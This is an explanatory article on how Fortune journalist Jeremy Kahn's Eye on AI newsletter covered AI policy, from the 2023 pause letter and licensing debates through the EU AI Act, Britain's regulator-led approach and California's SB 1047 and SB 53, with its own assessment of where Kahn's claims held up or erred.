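# Jeremy Kahn's Eye on AI newsletter on AI safety law and policy

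## What is Eye on AI, and how did Kahn first cover AI regulation?

Eye on AI is a newsletter about artificial intelligence from the American business magazine Fortune. Its lead author is Jeremy Kahn, the magazine's AI editor, who has used it to report and comment on governments' attempts to regulate AI, including the European Union's AI Act, a California bill called SB 1047, promises AI companies made at the White House, and a series of international summits. Kahn writes as a business journalist, not as a lawyer or safety researcher, and in his early essays he often asks who would gain from a proposed rule.

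According to Fortune's *Jeremy Kahn* profile, he started at the magazine in New York in 1997 and left in 2004. He was later managing editor of the New Republic, reported from New Delhi from 2007 to 2011, and spent eight years at Bloomberg before returning to Fortune in 2019. He works from London and wrote a 2024 book, *Mastering AI*. He also leads the small team that covers AI for Fortune and "writes and edits" the newsletter, according to MWC Barcelona's conference biography, *Jeremy Kahn*.

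### The newsletter and who writes it

Fortune says Eye on AI covers how AI is changing business, including the companies that build it, the large corporations that buy it, and the effects on the economy and society. So its likely reader is a manager or investor with no training in AI law. In 2023 the newsletter was free and went out by email on Tuesdays, with an extra edition near the end of most months.

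Kahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman tells senators he wants to see A.I. licensed* (2023) has all the usual parts of an issue from that period. The signed essay at the start is written in the first person and often gives an opinion. Short news items follow, mostly summarising other outlets' reporting; that week they included a hoax opinion article in the Irish Times and deepfake claims in the Turkish election. The next item covers research, in this case a method for using a language model to help train itself to follow written principles. After links to other Fortune stories, the issue closes with "Brainfood", a longer reflection, this time on whether chatbots can shift people's political views without their noticing. More recent issues, such as *OpenAI is a drama company. Will that hurt its IPO chances?* (Kahn, 2026), open with a list of the edition's contents.

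Kahn did not write every issue. In Fortune's *Eye on AI* archive, he has the byline on 12 of the 15 issues from 10 January to 31 March 2023 and 12 of the 13 from 16 May to 28 July. Sage Lazzaro, a contributing writer, took over on 1 August and wrote every listed issue through the end of the year except one in December by Alexei Oreskovic. Kahn returned on 2 January 2024, and the two then alternated, with Kahn usually writing on Tuesdays and Lazzaro on Thursdays. By September 2025, Kahn was sharing the newsletter with two other Fortune journalists, Sharon Goldman and Beatrice Nolan. Goldman still had a byline there in February 2026.

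During Lazzaro's five months, President Biden issued his executive order on AI, the first international AI safety summit took place, and negotiators reached a political deal on the EU's AI Act. She wrote the issue of 31 October 2023, which called that week the "World Cup" of AI policy, and the issue on the AI Act's passage in March 2024, so neither is evidence of what Kahn thought.

### Events and terms

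In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary public commitments at the White House to follow safety practices, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and around the same time Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December, as Meyer (2023) reported for another Fortune newsletter in *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*. The European Parliament passed it in March 2024. A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and a third summit followed in Paris in February 2025. In November 2025 the White House delayed an executive order against state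 AI laws, as Kahn (2025) reported in *Outside the U.S. and Europe, the momentum of China’s open source AI*. When a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, lawyers call it pre-emption.

Much of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The AI Act calls a model that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots, a "general-purpose AI model". In 2023 Kahn and the people he interviewed usually said "foundation model" for much the same thing. The Act uses "systemic risk" for the large-scale harm that the most capable of these models could cause. Catastrophic risk means mass casualties or comparable damage, for example through AI-aided weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. An open-weight model, which Kahn usually calls "open-source", has trained parameters that anyone can download and alter.

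### The pause letter

The first big regulatory story of 2023 was an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They also called for new regulators, audits and liability rules. Kahn (2023) covered the letter as news on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*.

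Two days later, Kahn returned to Musk's letter in an essay for the newsletter. Its headline began "Everyone wants better A.I. governance" and went on to mention the many people who disliked the letter. This separates the letter's call for governance from its call for a pause, since a reader could want regulators and audits but still think a pause was a bad idea or impossible. However, the headline describes other people's reactions and doesn't clearly show Kahn's own view of a pause.

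People objected to the letter for different reasons. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) associated its argument with "longtermist" critics of AI, who give great weight to humanity's distant future and therefore to risks that could end it. People worried about harms that AI was already causing could find that the wrong emphasis. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, raised a practical problem with talk of pulling the plug, telling Axios, "I'm not sure there is a single plug." Many laboratories in several countries were training models, and a promise by some of them would not bind the others. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reported that by June Musk was saying he had not thought anyone would agree to the pause. In his case, at least, that makes the letter look more like an alarm than a policy proposal, though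 other signatories may well have meant it literally.

### Licensing, and who gains from it

Kahn gave his own views in his essay of 16 May, the day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Altman asked for safety testing before release and some kind of licensing for AI systems above a certain level of capability. Kahn thought the senators went easy on him. He asked why OpenAI should be allowed to learn about risks by releasing products and watching how people abuse them, when drug and car companies may not. He also asked whether OpenAI would tell a government agency how big GPT-4 was and what data it had used, and why it had let Microsoft build Bing Chat on a version of GPT-4 that it knew to be less safe than the one in ChatGPT.

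His main argument was about competition. Companies such as OpenAI sell access to models that they keep on their own servers, and Kahn counted free, downloadable models among their biggest competitive threats. A licence would presumably require its holder to control how people use the model. A company that runs its own model can at least try to do this, but a developer who has published the weights cannot, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. So a rule that looks neutral would burden the proprietary companies' rivals most. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules that only they can meet.

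Altman had acknowledged that danger in the hearing and said he did not want to stop the open-source community. Kahn was not satisfied, because Altman had suggested drawing the line at capabilities such as influencing someone's political views, and open-weight models could already do that.

The argument about motive is plausible, but it does not settle whether licensing is a good idea. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist and a prominent critic of the industry, told the same hearing that he favoured licensing too. Nobody can keep safeguards on a published model, which explains why OpenAI might like a licensing rule but is also a reason to worry about publishing very dangerous models. Kahn seems to have seen the difficulty. He wrote that effective regulation would be impossible "without figuring out what to do about the open-source models", and urged the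 senators to call witnesses from that side, including Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

### Washington in June

Kahn's issue of 27 June carried the headline "U.S. efforts to regulate A.I. gather steam". Two events the previous week supported this. On 20 June, Biden met AI experts, researchers and advocates in San Francisco and spoke of risks to society, the economy and national security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023). The next day, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer launched SAFE Innovation, a plan for AI legislation, at a Washington think tank (transcript in CSIS (2023)).

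The momentum did not last in the Senate. Eleven months later, a group of senators released conclusions that put off the question of rules but urged the government to spend billions on AI, according to Lazzaro (2024) in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*. Opponents of broad federal rules argue that the industry already regulates itself and that more laws would make the country lose its lead over foreign competitors. Other analysts say the choice between regulation and innovation is a false one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

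### The atom bomb and the airliner

In *The atom bomb or the airliner?*, published on 30 June, Kahn (2023) discussed the analogies people were using to argue for different kinds of regulator. He started from the premise that political fights depend on framing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had just been in Brussels, where the EU was finishing the AI Act, and had tried several analogies on a group of reporters that included Kahn.

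Microsoft was promoting a package of rules at the time. It wanted "safety brakes" that let humans take back control of automated systems in power grids and other critical infrastructure. It also wanted checks modelled on banks' duty to know their customers, and licences for anyone building highly capable foundation models or running the large data centres that train them.

Smith favoured civil aviation as the model for international regulation. Governments created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 1944, and Kahn put its membership at 192 countries. This approach implies a regulator that sets common safety rules, which countries agree on and national authorities apply. Smith argued that aircraft makers test for safety during design and construction, that monitoring continues once the aircraft is flying, and that people were proposing much the same for foundation models.

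Kahn noted that the comparison to aviation sounds harmless, since everybody wants planes that cross borders and stay in the air. But he also pointed out that only a handful of companies can compete in selling airliners, partly because the standards are so hard to meet. Critics of Microsoft's plan feared the same outcome for AI. Kahn does not mention that a general-purpose model is also harder to test. A regulator can list the ways an airliner might fail and test for them because it has one job, but can't do the same for a model whose users keep finding new things to do with it.

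Altman and Marcus had instead proposed a nuclear model, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. This model implies a much more intrusive body. Fortune (2023) had reported in May that Altman wanted an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards and restrict deployment. He had in mind "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, not every chatbot.

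Kahn commented mostly on the imagery of the comparison, which brings mushroom clouds to mind. His wording also conflates nuclear power with nuclear weapons, which obscures the IAEA's actual work of tracking physical material that is scarce and hard to make. A model is a file, so an agency could not track it in the same way once someone had published it. The analogy works better for the data centres and specialised chips that training requires, since those are large, expensive and few. Even in nuclear oversight, the agency has a mixed record. North Korea expelled its inspectors and later tested a bomb. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the IAEA model had already failed.

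Smith switched to a comparison with cars when Kahn asked him about regulatory capture. He said millions of people have managed to get driving licences, so licensing need not shut out open-source developers. This implies a test that most applicants can pass. But a driving licence covers the person who uses a car, while Microsoft wanted to license the people who build the models. A closer comparison would be the approval a manufacturer needs before it can sell a new car, which few hobbyists get. Kahn suggested that Smith might have had good reason not to use the airliner comparison here.

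Cars came up again when Kahn asked whether foundation models could comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text scraped from the internet, and they can hardly guarantee that it contains no personal information. Smith compared the model to an engine and the finished application to the car. A safe car needs a safe engine and much else, and he thought many of the GDPR issues probably involved the car as much as the engine. His comparison implies that a regulator would divide duties between the company that makes the model and the companies that build products on it. That division makes sense for many risks, but it doesn't answer Kahn's question, because if the model was trained on personal data, a company that builds an application on it has no easy way to remove that data. Kahn told readers that if they were confused, they were not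 alone.

He did not say which analogy he preferred or which would prevail. He concluded that Microsoft had an interest in having people think of AI as one more familiar and mostly benign technology. Three years later, Altman was using both analogies. In a July 2026 Financial Times article, he proposed a US-led international forum and cited aviation safety rules, financial standards and the IAEA as models, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The forum would make AI available to countries and companies that follow its rules, an arrangement similar to the original nuclear bargain, in which states got help with civilian reactors in return for accepting inspectors.

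## How did Kahn judge the EU AI Act and Britain's alternative?

Kahn gave his fullest verdict on the AI Act in his issue of 6 February 2024 (Kahn (2024), in *On AI regulation, the EU and the U.K. set wildly divergent courses*). The EU had settled the law's final text the previous Friday, and the British government published a policy with a lighter approach on the day the issue came out. Kahn sympathised with critics who found the EU's rules too heavy, but he liked the basic design of the rules. He also had doubts about Britain's approach.

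### What the Act requires

The Act regulates AI systems by what people use them for, and general-purpose models by what they can do. The European Commission's *AI Act* sets out four levels of risk for systems. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminately scraping photos to build face-recognition databases. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies may sell and use these systems, but they must manage the risks, keep records and let people oversee the results. At the third level, companies mainly have to be open with users. A chatbot's maker, for example, must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. The Act adds no duties for other systems, and the Commission thinks most AI systems pose little or no risk.

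The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations, dividing the models into two classes. Every provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

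The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took at least 10^25 computing operations, a threshold given in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*. The threshold is a proxy for the underlying test, which is harder to measure. The law firm BCLP describes that test as the model's impact on the EU market, either through its reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, rights or society.

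Kahn told readers that the ordinary class covered nearly every chatbot then on the market, and that the systemic-risk class seemed to apply only to models more powerful than any that existed. He was probably wrong about the systemic-risk class. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated that its training took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, about twice the systemic-risk threshold. The mistake mattered little to his readers at the time, because the duties for general-purpose models did not start until August 2025, but it does affect his argument about open-weight models.

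### Too heavy-handed?

Kahn's main evidence was a "one page" flow chart that Tom Whittaker and colleagues at the law firm Burges Salmon had drawn to guide clients through the Act. Kahn joked that it fit on one page only if the page was a papyrus scroll, and he found it hard to look at the chart and disagree with the critics. He also said the Act was nearly 900 pages long, but that seems to be the length of a working document that printed rival drafts side by side. The published law has 113 articles and is 144 pages long.

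Kahn thought the EU AI Act would further slow companies that were already hesitant to put AI into practice because they worried about cost, ethics, security and false outputs. He thought some might also decide not to sell AI in Europe, as OpenAI had at times threatened. American readers could not ignore the law, because it covers foreign firms with European customers. Kahn had expected this since the EU's first policy paper on the subject, as he wrote in Kahn (2020), *The problem with the EU’s A.I. strategy*.

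The flow chart probably exaggerates the burden on a typical business, since most uses of AI fall outside the high-risk level. But the high-risk uses include common ones such as hiring and lending, and a large company could easily have several high-risk systems. It is also unclear that rules slow adoption overall. The Act's testing duties are meant to reduce two of the problems Kahn listed, security risks and false outputs. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has argued that regulation can build the trust on which innovation depends. Kahn gave no estimate of the delay he expected, so the question is hard to settle.

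The big American developers have mostly stayed in Europe. Meta said in July 2024 that it would keep its upcoming multimodal models out of the EU, but its complaint was mainly about data protection law. In August 2026 Anthropic explained how it was adding hidden statistical marks to its models' text to comply with the Act. A critic at Techdirt objected that this would most burden people who use the tools properly. That burden is real, but it differs from losing access to the product.

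Kahn thought other countries, including the United States, could borrow the idea of matching duties to risk. He also welcomed the final text's clearer guidance on which uses are unlikely to count as high-risk, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. But someone can support matching duties to risk and still object to the duties the Act imposes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems in particular.

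### Can open-weight developers follow?

Kahn's most original argument concerned open-weight models. It goes like this:

1. Open models come close to the best closed ones after about six months, and are often smaller and cheaper to run.
2. The best closed models will soon enter the systemic-risk class, so open models will reach the same level shortly afterwards.
3. Developers in that class must reduce risks such as help with biological weapons.
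4. Open developers cannot do this by controlling how people use a published model, the problem he had already raised about licensing in 2023, and suing over a broken licence won't stop a bioterrorist.
5. So it isn't clear that open developers will be allowed to follow.

The first step has held up well. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) found a cybersecurity lag close to Kahn's. The gap is smaller on general benchmarks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Kahn was too cautious on the second step if the estimate for GPT-4 is right, because closed models had already passed the threshold.

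The Act's final text exempts free and open-source models from some requirements, which Kahn called a "sop to France", home of the open-weight developer Mistral. He described the benefit as lighter risk assessments, but the exemption mostly spares developers from documenting how their models work. They still have to publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. The exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk class, so Kahn was right that it would not protect the most capable open models.

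However, the Act doesn't ban publishing such a model. It requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer can do much of that before release by testing for dangerous abilities, leaving hazardous material out of the training data or holding back the weights, but it can't withdraw a published model or monitor how people use it. Kahn's fourth step is therefore strongest for models dangerous enough to need continuing control, and fairly weak for models that merely pass the computing threshold.

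The Act does not specify how to reduce systemic risk, so the EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Under the code, developers in the systemic-risk class should judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, and guard its weights against theft until they publish or delete them. Ending that protection at publication makes sense only if the drafters thought some open releases would be lawful. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act and can show compliance in another way, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

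Among developers of open models, Mistral signed the code but Meta refused. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

So far the threshold has not stopped open releases. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model, which it says took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission could still challenge such a release, which would properly answer Kahn's question.

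According to Fortune's list of his articles, Kahn returned to the subject in October 2024 with an issue on Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and his case for open models. Four months later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, the headline of Kahn (2025), *DeepSeek has tilted the balance towards open source AI*, included the words "big security issues remain".

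### Making companies pay for harm

The EU had also planned to enforce the Act through private lawsuits. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which Kahn covered the next day (Kahn (2022), in *The EU is crafting liability laws for A.I. products that cause injuries*). Someone harmed by an opaque AI system might have no way to find out what went wrong, so the proposal would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems, within limits meant to protect trade secrets. If a company had neglected its duties under the AI Act, such as testing or monitoring, the court could presume that this had led to the harm unless the company showed otherwise.

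Kahn called this link a "clever twist" because it gave companies another reason to obey the Act. He expected American state legislatures to look to the EU rules as a model.

Kahn overstated one part of the proposal when he wrote of a "presumption of liability". The proposal contained a "presumption of causality", as the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2022) explained. A claimant would still have had to show that the company was at fault before the court would presume a connection between that fault and what the AI did.

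Kahn also conflated two proposals. The AI directive dealt with claims based on fault, and on the same day the Commission proposed a separate update of its 1985 product liability law, according to Inside Privacy. The update, not the directive, covered software makers and data loss, and it did not require victims to prove fault, according to Mondaq.

This affects the objection Kahn reported from Ursula Pachl of the European consumer group BEUC. She said people harmed by AI services would be worse protected than people hurt by ordinary goods, because they would have to prove the operator was at fault. Her complaint is fair for claims against, say, a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications. But Kahn presented it as a contrast between AI and products such as lawnmowers, and the other proposal would have let someone injured by a defective AI product sue its maker without proving fault.

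The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The EU did adopt the product liability update in 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### The delay, and which duties apply now

By late 2025 the Commission was retreating on the AI Act itself. Citing the Financial Times, Nolan (2025) reports in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* that it was considering softer rules after objections from technology companies and the US government. On 19 November it proposed a delay, which some experts and members of the European Parliament regretted, Armangau (2025) reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. MacCarthy and Propp (2025) connect the change to increasing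 doubts in Europe that regulation brings growth in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*.

Another reason was that companies needed technical standards for meeting the high-risk duties, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Kahn had already written in February 2024 that the EU had left most of the specific standards and procedures for later. That criticism has held up better than his warning about companies leaving.

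The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start, as the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* noted. Raposo thinks it only bought time and left the excessive demands in place. These are the main dates now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices |
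| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material; marking duty for certain content generators already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
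| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

As of December 2026, the bans and the duties on model developers apply, but the high-risk duties do not. The businesses Kahn was most worried about, which use AI to hire or lend, have another year to comply. The Commission can now demand access to frontier models, although its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

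Kahn does not seem to have written an issue about the code of practice or the proposed delay. Fortune's list of his articles from the summer of 2025 has no headline on the code, and its list for that November and December has none on the delay. He may have mentioned either in a short news item, but there is no signed essay that shows whether the delay met his objections.

### Britain, and the middle ground

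Britain chose not to write a new AI law. In a March 2023 paper, the government proposed that existing regulators, such as those for finance, medicines, competition and data protection, apply five broad principles within their own fields (Heywood, 2024). The principles were safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. The government confirmed the plan on 6 February 2024.

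Kahn thought this would let many businesses adopt AI faster. He was less impressed by the £10 million set aside to improve regulators' skills, since leading AI researchers were earning millions each. He also found it ironic that Britain was spending £100 million on an AI Safety Institute to study the most theoretical danger while leaving more immediate ones to existing law.

Kahn's main objection, made in a single bracketed sentence, was that Britain and the United States had also waited before regulating the internet and social media, "and look where that got us". The comparison has some force, because Britain did not pass its Online Safety Act until 2023, long after the big platforms had become part of daily life. It works less well for a bank's lending software, since banks already answer to a financial regulator. The regulatory gap is widest for general-purpose models, which are used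 in every regulator's field but are not the responsibility of any one regulator.

*UK Versus EU* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, favored the British approach. It argued that month that a less rigid framework let companies innovate faster and left the government room to adapt. The EU's missed deadlines give that argument some support. But flexibility is only useful if a government eventually uses it, and Britain still has no general AI law.

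Kahn ended by suggesting that the United States might find the middle ground this time, borrowing from both London and Brussels. Nearly three years later it hasn't, at least at federal level. Congress has passed no general AI law, and in December 2025 the White House was working to block AI regulation. *The times they are a-changin'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that public pressure was softening the White House's position by May 2026. In a 2 July headline in Fortune's newsletter archive, Kahn called US AI policy "still a mess".

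## What did Kahn say about SB 1047, and why did he want national rules?

California's SB 1047 was the most serious American attempt in 2024 to put binding rules on frontier models. Kahn (2024) discussed the bill in *Nvidia earnings and California's landmark AI bill* on 27 August, when it was days from a vote in the State Assembly. He wanted companies to face rules of this kind, but he wanted the federal government to write them. He got two details of the bill wrong, and his conclusion that the companies had never meant their calls for regulation goes further than his evidence.

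### What the bill required

Kahn told readers that the bill was aimed at catastrophic risk from models costing more than $100 million to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed the Assembly the day after his issue, covered only models that also took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was well below the bill's computing threshold.

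Developers of these models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", which the bill defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
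- other harms of comparable severity

Kahn's summary was close to this but left out the last item. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been at fault if its model repeated a chemistry textbook.

Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol with a testing procedure, and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

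The shutdown duty was narrower than Kahn described. It covered training and the copies a developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off a model that other people had downloaded. But the duty of care also covered modified versions, which was still a problem for open-weight developers. Responsibility passed to whoever modified the model only if they did a very large amount of fine-tuning, initially 3 × 10^25 operations, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. The original developer might therefore have been responsible for small changes it could not prevent. Kahn had already raised this difficulty about licensing and the EU's AI Act.

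### What the August amendments removed

Kahn thought lobbying had significantly weakened SB 1047. The original version would have created a state agency to check that companies complied. If the agency found that they weren't following the right protocols, the attorney general could have sued for negligence, even before a model was trained. Kahn overstated both changes when he wrote that the amended bill no longer created the regulator and that the state could sue only after a catastrophe.

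The final bill still created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, among others. The board had to approve the state's rules on audits and on which models the law covered. The bill no longer included the Frontier Model Division, which an earlier California State Assembly analysis had placed under the board. Kahn was right that the attorney general would now do most of the supervising. But a later Assembly analysis called the board "a new state agency", and the board's power over the rules would have mattered as models changed.

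The text allowed lawsuits seeking fines when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, even if the harm fell far short of a catastrophe, or when it posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The attorney general could also seek an injunction before any harm had happened. So the state could probably have gone to court to stop a company from releasing a model that had failed its own safety tests.

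The amendments weakened enforcement, because a company that merely neglected its paperwork no longer risked a large fine. When fines applied, they could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fine would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

### Were the companies insincere?

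Kahn thought the bill's passage would be "a watershed moment" for American AI regulation. Congress had passed no AI law, and he didn't expect one until well after the 2024 election. Because so many AI companies are in California, he thought the state's law might become a national standard in practice.

Kahn was harsher about the companies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, but Altman had asked Congress for regulation in 2023, and Microsoft had proposed know-your-customer checks much like the bill's. Under the bill, operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers and ask whether they planned to train a covered model. Kahn wrote of the companies' earlier statements, "We should never have given them the benefit of the doubt." He called the debate a "mask-off moment", a phrase he borrowed from The Nation, a left-wing magazine.

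Kahn weakens this argument at the end of the same essay, where he says that state-by-state regulation doesn't make much sense and that the country urgently needs national rules. OpenAI gave nearly the same reason for opposing the bill. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that OpenAI told Newsom regulation should be left to the federal government, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. If Kahn could hold that view in good faith, so could OpenAI. Microsoft could also have liked the customer checks and disliked the liability.

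Kahn could reasonably reply that supporting the bill would not have stopped OpenAI from getting national rules later, since the bill gave way to federal law wherever the two conflicted. Congress was not about to act, so defeating the bill meant no binding rules for the time being. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, also argued that it matched safety commitments many of the companies had already made voluntarily. OpenAI's opposition is evidence about its priorities, but it doesn't prove that Altman's request to Congress was insincere.

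The industry was also divided. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have faced the same duties, supported the bill but said it was a "tough call". Anthropic pushed for changes to the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) described Anthropic as a cautious supporter, but Brice reported that the company declined to take an explicit side in its letter to Newsom.

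The companies' later conduct is mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance in June 2026, according to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, noted that OpenAI published its framework in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, as one would expect if the company meant what it said about federal rules. But OpenAI's president was also helping to fund a political campaign group that wanted to override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

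Publishing a framework costs little, and the campaign money went towards removing laws. I think the record best supports the reading in Stan's headline, that the companies care a great deal about who regulates them. The federal bills that members of Congress proposed in late 2026 are a better test than SB 1047 was, because nobody can object to them for being state laws.

### The opponents and the veto

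Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, argued in a Fortune opinion article that the bill was well meant but would harm American innovation. The bill would have covered her start-up, World Labs, which had raised $230 million, only if it spent more than $100 million training a single model. Two other leading researchers, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, also opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, urged a veto, and OpenAI warned that businesses might leave the state.

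The cost threshold exempted nearly all start-ups and university laboratories from the bill's direct duties. The argument that the bill would harm innovation is stronger for those who build on other people's open-weight models. If Meta had been held responsible for other people's modifications, it might have stopped publishing its best models, and everyone who relied on them would have lost out.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size rather than use. He said it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also thought a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42*.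 A sister organisation of the Center co-sponsored the bill.

Newsom had a point about size, since a smaller model can also be dangerous and training keeps getting cheaper. The bill would have let the state update the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation. His point about use is weaker. It suits software that screens job applicants, where the harm depends on the setting, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous wherever people use it.

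Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill*, so his veto was not an endorsement of national rules either. He also asked Li and other researchers to help design new guardrails. Days before the veto, he had said that decisions on bills like this one depended on how persuasive "the last person on the call" was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

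Kahn does not seem to have published an opinion on the veto. Brice wrote Fortune's news report, and Andrew Nusca covered the decision in another of the magazine's newsletters. The Eye on AI issue *California Governor’s desk overflows with AI bills* (Lazzaro, 2024) came out ten days before the veto.

### SB 53 and the fight over pre-emption

Wiener followed SB 1047 with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It was the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* Large developers must publish their safety protocols and may not punish whistleblowers, according to Nolan's (2025) *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*. They must also report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI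 Safety Reporting Requirements*. SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

As the title of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* suggests, the law was a compromise with the industry. Even so, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that it regulates how companies develop AI and could squeeze out start-ups. Lima-Strong's *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reported that he wanted the federal government to lead.

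Kahn doesn't seem to have written an essay on the signing, but he has since treated the law as significant. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), he repeated computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. He added that California's law had made this less true, but that it still held at the federal level. A month later, the contents list of *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) included a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI was violating the law.

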